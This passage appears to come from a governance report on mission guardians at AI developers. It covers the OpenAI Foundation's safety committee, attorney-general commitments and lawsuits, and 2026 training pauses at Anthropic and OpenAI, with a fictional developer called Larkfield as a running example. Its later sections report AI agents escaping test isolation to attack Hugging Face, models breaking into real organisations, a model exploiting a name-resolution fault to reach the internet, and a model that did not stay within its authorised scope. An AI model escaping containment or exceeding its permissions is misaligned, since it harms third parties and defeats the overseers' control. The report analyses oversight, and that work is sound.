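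Sutskever's deposition contains the best evidence for this reading. He wrote in the memo that Altman's previous employer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, and he never checked it with that executive. He also suggested in the memo that the directors speak to several named colleagues, but he did not know whether any director had done so. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but also said he had learned no facts that changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo matter.

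Critics can also fault the independent directors' judgment. In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. He thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and at one point he supported removing her from the board. A month later, by his account, she was the director most in favor of merging with Anthropic. Employees who heard that the company's destruction might fit its mission could easily have seen this as a plan to hand OpenAI to a rival.

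The merger talks are easier to defend than they sound. When OpenAI created the capped-profit company, it said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values to avoid a dangerous race, even if investors received nothing. The directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying the company would serve that mission, but he was sure they did not exist in November 2023.

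The critics are right about the process. A board that accuses its chief executive of lying ought to check its evidence with the people named in it and have a statement ready for the staff. If the directors had done both, they might have kept Murati's support and persuaded some employees to wait. But preparation would not have removed the share sale or Microsoft's job offers, and Altman might have learned of a longer inquiry and stopped it. Aprill and colleagues conclude that Altman had amassed so much power that he, not the board, was in charge.

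A board could more easily explain a dismissal over a failed safety test. Suppose Larkfield's directors dismissed their chief executive for insisting on a launch after such a failure. They could show employees the test report and the written policy that the launch would have broken. OpenAI's directors had a year's worth of screenshots about Sam Altman's honesty, most of them from an executive who then signed the letter against the board.

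## The OpenAI Foundation, its safety committee and the attorneys general

After Altman's return, OpenAI's leaders tried to end the nonprofit's control of the company. They dropped the plan under pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still chooses the company's directors. Since October 2025, OpenAI has also had written safety commitments to the two states. In November 2026, California sued the company and the Foundation together.

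### The plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI wanted to raise more money, and in December 2024 it said it might turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would own shares but have no control (Los Angeles Times, *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI’s for-profit transition*, 2025). In March 2025, the Japanese investor SoftBank led a $40 billion funding round on terms that let it invest less if OpenAI did not change its structure by the end of the year. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* puts the possible reduction at $10 billion.

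More than 50 Californian nonprofits, foundations and labour groups asked the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop the change. Musk, who had helped found and fund the nonprofit, was already suing. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Ten days later its lawyers told Bonta in a letter, which Obsolete obtained, that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the company's unusual governance. But SoftBank's finance chief said of the new plan that "nothing has really changed" for his company. That was roughly true of the money, because the new plan still abolished the cap on investors' profits, and the nonprofit exchanged its claim to everything above the cap for an ordinary block of shares. The plans differed more on control, because the first would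 have taken away the nonprofit's power over the board.

The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. The Foundation received about 26% of the company, then worth $130 billion, CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors had the rest. By September 2026 the Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers who had opposed the restructuring. The Foundation's control does not depend on its percentage, because it comes from a separate class of stock called Class N. (Anthropic also has a Class N, but that one carries no ordinary votes.)

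### What OpenAI promised the two states

Jennings announced her decision not to object in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Bonta signed an agreement with the nonprofit, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The two sets of commitments mostly match. These are the ones in the California memorandum that matter most for a release decision:

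| Subject | Commitment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Company directors | Only the Foundation appoints them, and it can remove them | Whether shareholders can remove them too |
| Duty on safety and security | Directors must consider only the mission | Which decisions count as safety decisions |
| Safety and Security Committee | Belongs to the Foundation; can halt a release; gets "an effective approval right" by contract | Whether a release must wait for the committee's consent |
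| Committee's chair | Sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's; may attend all company board meetings | What happens if executives tell neither board about a test |
| Notice to California | 21 days before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights | Bonta has no veto |
| Disputes | San Francisco Superior Court | No fixed penalty |

The company also needs the Foundation's written approval before it sells its main assets or changes its charter in a way that specifically harms the Class N stock. The requirement covers charter changes made "by way of merger or otherwise", which should close the kind of gap that let The Trade Desk leave Delaware with a simple majority vote.

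The duty to consider only the mission is far stricter than the balancing that Delaware law requires of other PBCs. If Larkfield, the fictional developer with a failed safety test, had the same rule, a director could not vote to launch on the grounds that a delay would cost $600 million. The rule stops directors from openly trading safety for profit, but they could still argue that the mission requires a careful developer to stay ahead.

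It also applies only to "safety and security issues". Under the memorandum, these include everything the safety committee decides. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not otherwise said publicly how it interprets the phrase. Launching a month early could look like an ordinary commercial decision, even if it meant a month less of testing.

The contract behind the committee's approval right is not public either. According to the memorandum, the right should be "consistent with current practice", meaning practice before the restructuring, but outsiders don't know what that practice was. They therefore can't tell whether a launch can go ahead if the committee doesn't respond.

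If OpenAI breaks a commitment, Bonta can ask the San Francisco court to order it to comply. The memorandum stays in force until both sides agree in writing to end it. Bonta also decided not to oppose the restructuring on the condition that the information OpenAI gave him was accurate and complete, so he could try to reopen the deal if OpenAI had misled him. But a judge would be very reluctant to undo the restructuring after many people had bought shares in the company.

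### A halt order, from test to courtroom

Suppose Larkfield has OpenAI's structure, and its chief executive receives the report of the failed test three weeks before the launch. She wants to launch anyway.

The committee's chair is entitled to whatever safety information the company's directors receive, so if the chief executive tells the directors nothing, the chair receives nothing either. The approval right better protects the chair from being kept uninformed, if it requires the company to bring each model to the committee before release.

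OpenAI seems to submit models for review. Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". According to Not For Private Gain, he added that the committee had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. He did not say which models were delayed or for how long.

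By Friday, Larkfield's committee has read the report and ordered a four-month delay. In most cases the company would comply. If the chief executive refuses, the Foundation can replace the company's directors with people who will dismiss her. Only the Foundation holds the stock with the power to appoint directors, so this could take only a few days. It can also sue the company for breaking the contract that gives the committee its approval right. The Foundation is a separate organisation and a party to that contract, so it should be able to sue where the Ben & Jerry's directors could not.

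Both routes normally require a majority of the Foundation's directors. If most of them side with the chief executive, the committee needs the attorney general's help. The memorandum does not require anyone to tell the attorney general that the company has ignored a halt order, so the committee's chair would have to call him. If the chair calls at the start of the second week, the state's lawyers have two weeks to gather evidence and ask for a temporary restraining order, which a California judge can grant within a day or two in an emergency. That is probably enough time, unless the chair spends those two weeks trying to persuade his colleagues before he calls.

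### The same people on both boards

Most of the Foundation directors Kolter would be trying to persuade also sit on the company's board. In early September 2026 he was the only one who did not. OpenAI had promised to add a second director who sat only on the Foundation's board within a year of the restructuring, and did so that month when Paul Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, joined that board and its safety committee.

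All the other Foundation directors serve on both boards, including Altman and Bret Taylor, who chairs both. In July OpenAI added the heads of two banks to both boards, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY. Not For Private Gain notes that both banks are big enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website.

Kolter and Christiano can't win a vote of the Foundation's board by themselves. Even on a safety committee of five, three members would also be directors of the company.

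Critics object that the Foundation's directors would be overseeing themselves. To stop a launch, most of them would have to overrule a decision they had approved, or at least allowed, as directors of the company. When the deal was announced, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)). Small signs suggest that the two organisations are hard to tell apart. A deputy general counsel of one of OpenAI's operating companies signed the California memorandum on the nonprofit's behalf. At the Musk trial, Taylor described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization".

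The attorneys general dealt with this objection mainly through the terms they negotiated. The committee's chair must be independent of the company's board, and directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training in their duties to each. More importantly, on safety questions directors have the same duty in both roles, because even company directors may consider only the mission. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told CalMatters that the committee is meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal. OpenAI did not answer the outlet's questions about how it would protect the Foundation's independence. It did agree that most of the company's directors would be independent, and Altman is the only director who works there. Kolter's testimony is also a partial answer to Weissman, who spoke seven months earlier.

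A director who sits on both the Foundation's and the company's boards has the same safety duty in each role, so the roles don't formally conflict over safety. But sharing a duty across both roles doesn't make him consider a decision afresh the second time. A majority of Foundation directors with no seat on the company's board would have been a much better safeguard than the two the states accepted.

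The committee also seems short of staff. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. In March, the Foundation announced at least $1 billion of spending for the year and was looking for an executive director (Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026)), but it still had no chief executive in September. Twenty specialists at $1 million each would cost 2% of $1 billion. The Foundation can also require the company to provide staff free of charge, and the Foundation's board has the final say if the two disagree about what it reasonably needs. But those employees would be checking the work of colleagues they expected to rejoin.

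Christiano's arrival helps because he can interpret safety tests himself. He does not appear to have joined out of loyalty to the company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

### Why an attorney general is not like a trustee

Anthropic's founders and investors defined its trustees' powers, and some of those people can probably change them. An attorney general's powers come from state law. In Delaware, Jennings represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". In California, Bonta supervises charities that hold assets in the state. If Larkfield's parent were a charity, an attorney general could act for the outsiders who can't sue its directors themselves. The job would not come with shares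 in the company, and staff could not frighten the official by threatening to resign.

The states have no seat at board meetings and no right to see every test result. Jennings needed outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis, to review a single transaction, and the review took more than a year. Bonta can make the Foundation pay for experts only when they review a transaction that requires 21 days' notice. His own office would have to pay for specialists to examine a failed safety test.

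Bonta also has to consider California's economy. The state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped to turn a budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The first commitment in Bonta's memorandum is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in California. Stopping an OpenAI release might put local jobs at risk, whereas the official who stopped the Hershey sale was protecting them. California and Delaware both elect their attorneys general, and a future one may care less about AI safety than Bonta or Jennings.

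Musk's private lawsuit to hold OpenAI to its original purpose failed in May 2026. The following month, BitcoinWorld's *State attorneys general launch investigation into OpenAI, subpoena issued by New York* reported that an appeal was likely. His defeat doesn't prevent the states from enforcing their own agreements, and the trial gave them new evidence. During the trial, a coalition of more than 50 organisations asked Bonta to revisit the 2025 deal (Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026)).

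### What the states did after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and spent more than two days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

The first states to respond had not been involved in the restructuring. Fifteen attorneys general, mostly from Republican states, told OpenAI to preserve its records and to stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack until it could show that the tests were safe (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Alabama issued a subpoena on 24 August.

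Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served his own subpoena at the end of the month. Delaware's Department of Justice had served one by early November, as Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. Bonta sued on 16 November.

He accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about the safety of its testing and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to a whole community. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests, according to the complaint as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI developer has found, and that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press'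 *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). No court has ruled on the allegations.

The fines Bonta is seeking could be tiny. California law allows $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the company and the Foundation would owe $400,000 between them, though a different way of counting could produce a far larger figure. The other remedies matter more. Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and take away any profits from the conduct he complains of. If some of that money came from the Foundation, he would be reducing the charitable assets his office is supposed to protect.

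Both claims rest on laws that also apply to companies with no nonprofit parent, so the suit is good evidence that a state will take on a leading AI developer despite the money at stake, but weaker evidence that the 2025 commitments give the state much extra power. By also suing the Foundation, Bonta is treating the body meant to guard OpenAI's mission as partly responsible.

Bonta's complaint suggests that even subpoenas may not get the state the information it needs. According to CyberScoop reporting relayed by The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the complaint describes OpenAI's answers as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. Bonta sued nearly four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, so an attorney general who learns of a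 danger from the news would act far too late to stop a launch like Larkfield's.

The safety committee's best-known power, halting a release, would not have helped in the attack because the agents ran on models that OpenAI was still testing. The committee also oversees model development and can require other safeguards. But OpenAI has said only that the committee will oversee the investigation, not whether anyone told it about earlier escapes.

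### What a stock market listing would change

In June 2026, OpenAI filed for a stock market listing, according to *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026). Reports in July gave possible listing dates from later that year to 2027.

A stock market listing would not cancel the commitments. The Foundation keeps its power over the board for as long as it holds the Class N stock, and the company needs the Foundation's approval to create most other kinds of stock that can vote for directors. A listing could also help outsiders if it led OpenAI to publish the contract that contains the safety committee's approval right.

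The memorandum lets the Foundation give up its Class N stock if the Foundation's board, most of whose members are also directors of the company, decides to. If that changed who controlled the company, Bonta would get 21 days' notice and would have to go to court to stop it. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the committee's contractual rights would survive a listing.

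The Foundation's own wealth is a subtler problem. Suppose that after a listing its stake is worth $200 billion, and the committee halts a major release. If the share price falls by 5%, the Foundation loses $10 billion, as much as it would give away in ten years at $1 billion a year. None of that money belongs to the directors, but some of it would have paid for medical research. Even under the duty to consider only the mission, a director could sincerely argue that losing it harms humanity more than a small risk from the model does.

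## What happened when training or release was at stake

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly paused training, restricted models or held them back. Executives announced these decisions, and there is no public evidence that the Long-Term Benefit Trust or the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee ordered any of them. Meta and Google, which have no mission guardian, made similar decisions in the same period.

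### Who signs off a release

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's frontier safety policy, normally make the final decision. They approve "Risk Reports", which assess the dangers of the company's models and explain why the benefits justify them, and they decide on any training or release plans that depend on the report. They send their decision to the board and the Trust promptly after making it.

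In one important exception, the trustees have a veto of their own and don't need a majority of the directors. Anthropic might conclude that the AI industry is exposing the world to a high level of risk, but go ahead because its own model adds little to the danger from competitors' models. The policy calls this reasoning marginal risk analysis. If it plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as an additional commitment for special cases. The *Wall Street Journal* may have had this veto in mind when it described the Trust as able to block important decisions.

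The veto has gaps, though. The policy does not name anyone to judge whether marginal risk played a "major role", so the judgment probably falls to the two people who would otherwise make the final decision. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each model. When it releases a much more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis, but it is unclear whether the Trust's approval right covers that analysis. The board can also change the whole policy after consulting the trustees, even if they object.

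On 29 April 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), the Trust also gained the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. The company also has to brief the trustees regularly on training, test results and safeguards. In a dispute over a launch, the briefings are probably more useful than the reviews, because reviewers have 30 days to comment. If Larkfield, the fictional developer with a failed test and a launch in three weeks, sent them a report on the first day, their comments could arrive nine days after the launch.

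OpenAI's committee has a stronger position on paper. Under the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, it oversees company leaders' decisions on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. In a document for that year's Paris summit on AI, OpenAI (2025) said the committee could also delay a release until the company had resolved its safety concerns. The agreement with California then promised the committee an approval right.

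But the framework is six months older than that agreement, so it can't explain how the approval right works. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, refers readers to the older document for the details of release decisions. The committee sees material changes to the newer framework, but only "for oversight". In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* again described the committee as overseeing safety decisions. It is still unclear whether a launch needs the committee's consent.

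*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The policies often used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as a pause, and often left unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. The scores measure only what companies promised, and a company can pause even if its policy is weak or later rewrite a strong one.

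### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions had committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't. Anthropic argued that the world might end up less safe if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued.

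The remaining pledges to delay are conditional. They apply to models that could fully automate the work of Anthropic's researchers, or that speed up AI progress dramatically:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
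| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safeguards | To delay until it matches them |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these pledges requires a delay in a close race against a careless competitor. They also wouldn't help with Larkfield's model, which can help someone break into a water utility but can't replace a research department. Anthropic says it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, and would strongly consider doing so in other cases.

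The timing looks bad. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the old policy's threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. A critic could say that Anthropic dropped its promise just as keeping it was about to become burdensome. A kinder explanation is that a rule tied to a threshold is not much use once nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. Both could be true. The old promise was also less strict than it sounded, because the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company rely on interim measures if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place immediately.

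Nobody has published what the trustees advised about the February rewrite. They gained procedural rights, first the veto over marginal-risk cases and then, in April, the powers over outside review. They may have asked for these rights in return for accepting the rewrite, or Anthropic's staff may have offered them to reassure critics.

Either way, the trustees did not stop Anthropic from weakening its central safety promise. They may not have wanted to, since a trustee who accepted the company's argument about careless competitors could have supported the change in good faith.

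### A refused contract and a restricted model

In the same week, Anthropic refused to give way to the US Department of Defense, which wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: the mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly rejected the department's terms. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with defence contractors.

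The contract was worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion by the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, so the label was a much greater danger than losing the contract.

This is the clearest case in 2026 of Anthropic accepting a serious commercial risk on principle. But there is no public sign that the trustees, or the directors they had chosen, told Amodei to refuse. The company's structure may still have helped him, because investors who disliked the refusal could not easily replace the board, and directors of a public benefit corporation can defend giving up revenue for the public's sake. The dispute also differs a little from Larkfield's, because it concerned how a customer might use a model that was already available, and no safety test had failed.

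The release of Claude Mythos Preview was a more typical decision. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to selected organisations that could use it to repair their own systems. The policy let the executives decide this themselves. Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else, but the cost is hard to estimate because the restricted release also brought the company a lot of attention and gave some large customers early access. A developer short of computing capacity might also ration a powerful model for a while, regardless of its views on safety.

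### Anthropic's pauses

During the summer, Anthropic paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In these simulated settings, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Anthropic also halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking skills. It announced both steps on 31 August, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

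One of the Trust's four board seats was still empty at the time, so the trustees' directors could not have forced a pause if the founders opposed it. They might have argued for a pause, but the company could also have paused without their urging, because another break-in would have harmed its business as well as the victims.

Anthropic later delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training. The company said it had decided this independently of any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. The delay is a small departure from what Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus in October, which was that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators but would not slow frontier development on its own.

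If no incident forced the delay, the company's mission becomes a more likely explanation, but so do ordinary causes such as late chips or unfinished research. It is unclear who made the decision or whether the Trust had any part in it.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI first paused training after agents it was testing attacked Hugging Face in July. In August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release while it strengthened their training environments. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August.

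A second cause was the company's own policy. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, even if the company has no plans to release it. OpenAI's executives were therefore following an existing rule, although Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that they were rewriting the framework at the same time.

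OpenAI said the new security standards had caused significant expense and delayed its research. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said that staff could not proceed with their work until their training runs met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Monitoring the models added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run them.

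The second pause came a few weeks later. On 20 September a model in training exploited a fault in the system that translates internet names into addresses, and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI said it was still working towards a full safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation.

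The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, about a fifth of the four months Larkfield needs. But some of OpenAI's work stopped for longer, and the company later said that suspending training had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to InfoCom.

The safety committee could have required safeguards in both cases, but its only publicly known role was to oversee the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Staff are better placed to stop a runaway agent because they can act faster than seven part-time directors could, even if the directors had perfect information. OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. A newer "Control Room" system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

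A committee is more useful in deciding when to restart training than when to stop it. By the time a restart is considered, the immediate danger has passed and executives are concerned about the delay. If OpenAI's committee refused to allow a restart until it had seen better evidence, that would show much more independence than agreeing to stop after an attack that had already made the news. OpenAI has not published who approved the restarts.

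### Astra and the model that did not follow it

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two days after the confirmation, the company began a limited release. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full capabilities.

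OpenAI gave up some sales to security professionals and probably annoyed other users whose harmless requests the model refused. But it still launched the model, so it lost far less from the limits than it would have from a long delay. The committee had the power to demand the limits or stop the release, but neither OpenAI nor its directors have reported that it used that power.

The closest real parallel to Larkfield's decision comes from OpenAI. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI held the model back while competitors were still releasing theirs, and in *Managing frontier AI risk* it presented the decision as part of its approach to safety.

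Even so, OpenAI may not have sacrificed much by shelving GPT-6.1. A bank that gives an agent access to its accounts does not want the agent to exceed its permissions, so a model with this fault would also have been a bad product. Larkfield's model is different because it would work well for paying customers while endangering people who had never bought it. OpenAI's limits on Astra's hacking abilities are therefore better evidence of concern for outsiders than its more dramatic decision to shelve GPT-6.1.

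Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, had testified in May that the committee had formally asked for two delays. His testimony is still the only direct public evidence that a mission guardian changed the timing of an AI company's model release. It can't explain the August and September decisions, because Kolter was describing earlier events. Paul Christiano joined the committee in September, but no public evidence connects his arrival to the shelving of GPT-6.1.

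### Similar decisions without a guardian

Mark Zuckerberg said on 15 September that Meta had also held back a version of its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Nobody at Meta could have forced him to hold it back, because he controls most of the votes.

Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September and restricted access to it at first. This is weaker evidence, because companies often introduce a new product to a few customers while they fix faults and add capacity. But the release closely resembled the limited releases at Anthropic and OpenAI.

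| Decision in 2026 | Who decided, as far as is known | Mission guardian's power and known role | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its general pledge to pause (February) | Executives and board | Trust had a consultative role; its advice is not public | None to the company, which gained freedom |
| Anthropic refuses the Defense Department's terms (February) | Amodei announced it | Trust could act through directors; no known role | A contract worth up to $200 million, and a threat to other business |
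| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview (April) | Executives, under the policy | Trust could act through directors; no known role | Sales to other customers |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments (summer) | Not public | Trust had three of six serving directors; no known role | Several weeks |
| Anthropic delays pretraining (reported by 1 December) | Not public | Trust could act through directors; no known role | Six weeks |
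| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning (August) | Company leaders announced it | Committee could require safeguards; it oversaw the investigation | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI limits Astra's hacking features (September) | Company leaders announced it | Committee could halt the release; no known role | Some sales, but not the launch |
| OpenAI stops training its most capable models (September) | Company leaders announced it | Committee could require safeguards; no known role | 11 days |
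| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Company leaders | Committee could halt the release; no known role | An October launch |
| Meta delays a Muse model (reported in September) | Zuckerberg announced it | None | Not public |
| Google restricts Gemini 4 Argon (September) | Google | None | Not public |

Meta's delay shows that a developer can hold back a model on safety grounds without a guardian. A guardian might still make delays longer, or make them happen when a founder like Zuckerberg would rather launch.

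Anthropic and OpenAI announced more pauses than Meta and Google did, but this isn't good evidence for guardians either. Anthropic and OpenAI also had the most serious known incidents, so they had more reasons to pause. And all four companies faced the same public alarm about hacking by AI agents, which may have made them all more cautious at the same time.

There are also far too few cases to tell whether a guardian makes a difference. Suppose that, faced with a bad test result, companies without a guardian delay 80% of the time and companies with one delay 90% of the time. Even though the guardian would be preventing half of the dangerous launches, a researcher would need about 200 comparable decisions from each group to detect the difference reliably. Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* and accepts that so few cases can reveal patterns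 but not causes, which is also true of four companies in one unusual year.

### Influence that leaves no record

A successful guardian might never have to use its powers. Suppose Larkfield's chief executive knows that the safety committee will refuse to approve a model that fails its test. She tells her staff to plan for a four-month delay rather than ask for approval, and the committee later approves a repaired model without objection. The committee caused the delay, but its minutes would look the same if it approved every model without checking.

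Guardians can also influence decisions through the directors they choose. A director whom Anthropic's trustees picked for her caution might persuade Amodei privately, without a vote. OpenAI's Foundation appoints every director of the company, so it could influence any decision the board discusses.

This explanation is plausible, but it is also convenient for defenders of these structures, because if silence is evidence that a guardian is working, nothing could count as evidence that it isn't. The February rewrite gives a reason to doubt the explanation. If fear of the Trust's reaction strongly constrained Anthropic's executives, they would have been unlikely to propose dropping the company's most important safety promise unless they already knew that the trustees agreed.

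Executives had many other reasons for caution, some of them probably sincere. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, spoke in August of "an incredible feeling of urgency" about improving security, according to Business Today. But ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that a lawsuit by California's attorney general accuses OpenAI of an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety.

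Legal liability could matter too. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published safety framework. A delay would cost Larkfield $600 million, so the fine alone would not change many decisions. Developers would have more to fear from a lawsuit by victims, a criminal inquiry or the loss of nervous corporate customers. Political pressure is also visible in how OpenAI linked its new programme of outside assessments to the accord it had signed at the White House.

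### Evidence that would settle it

The explanations do predict different things, and most of the evidence that could separate them probably already exists inside the companies.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The guardian ordered the decision | A dated refusal or request, and an earlier plan to launch |
| The guardian's chosen directors changed it | Board minutes in which those directors argued or voted differently from the rest |
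| Executives expected the guardian to object | Messages or testimony showing that they dropped a plan for that reason before presenting it |
| Executives acted from conviction | The same decision when the guardian was weak or absent, at a real cost and with no outside pressure |
| Executives feared liability | Legal advice that recommended the delay, especially soon before the decision |
| Customers demanded it | Contract terms or complaints about the specific fault |

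The most useful document would be the launch plan as it stood before the committee saw it, because researchers can't tell two possible cases apart without it. In one, OpenAI's executives meant to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and the committee told them not to, so the committee caused the delay. In the other, the executives brought the committee a plan that already included the delay, and researchers would have to ask why they wrote it that way.

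Anthropic's summer pauses took place while the Trust lacked a board majority, which is some evidence that the company didn't need the Trust to have a majority to be cautious. Researchers could also compare similar decisions before and after the guardians' membership changed, such as when the trustees filled their empty seat or when Christiano joined OpenAI's committee. These comparisons would be more informative if the companies published every serious safety dispute, including those that ended in a launch. Outsiders now hear mostly about the models that companies held back, so they can't tell how often a guardian stayed silent when it should have objected.

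Employees could also notice if a final decision differed from the one a Risk Report's authors had recommended, because Anthropic's policy requires the company to share each unredacted report with at least 200 of them. The policy protects staff who report breaches, but those reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, other executives and in some cases the board. It does not list the trustees as recipients.

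The outside assessors whom OpenAI announced in November will probably not answer the question. They come from four organisations, including METR, which will examine the monitoring and alignment of the company's largest reinforcement learning run. That could reveal whether a pause fixed the underlying problem, but the assessors are studying models and safeguards, not how the board makes decisions. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that only two of the four organisations seem to have permission to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an executive wrote to a colleague that the committee would never accept a launch, they most likely did so on Slack.

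Without giving anyone new access, OpenAI could start by naming the two models that Kolter's committee asked it to delay, giving their planned release dates, and saying whether its executives had wanted to go ahead with the releases.

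## How investors, staff and competitors defeat a safety mandate

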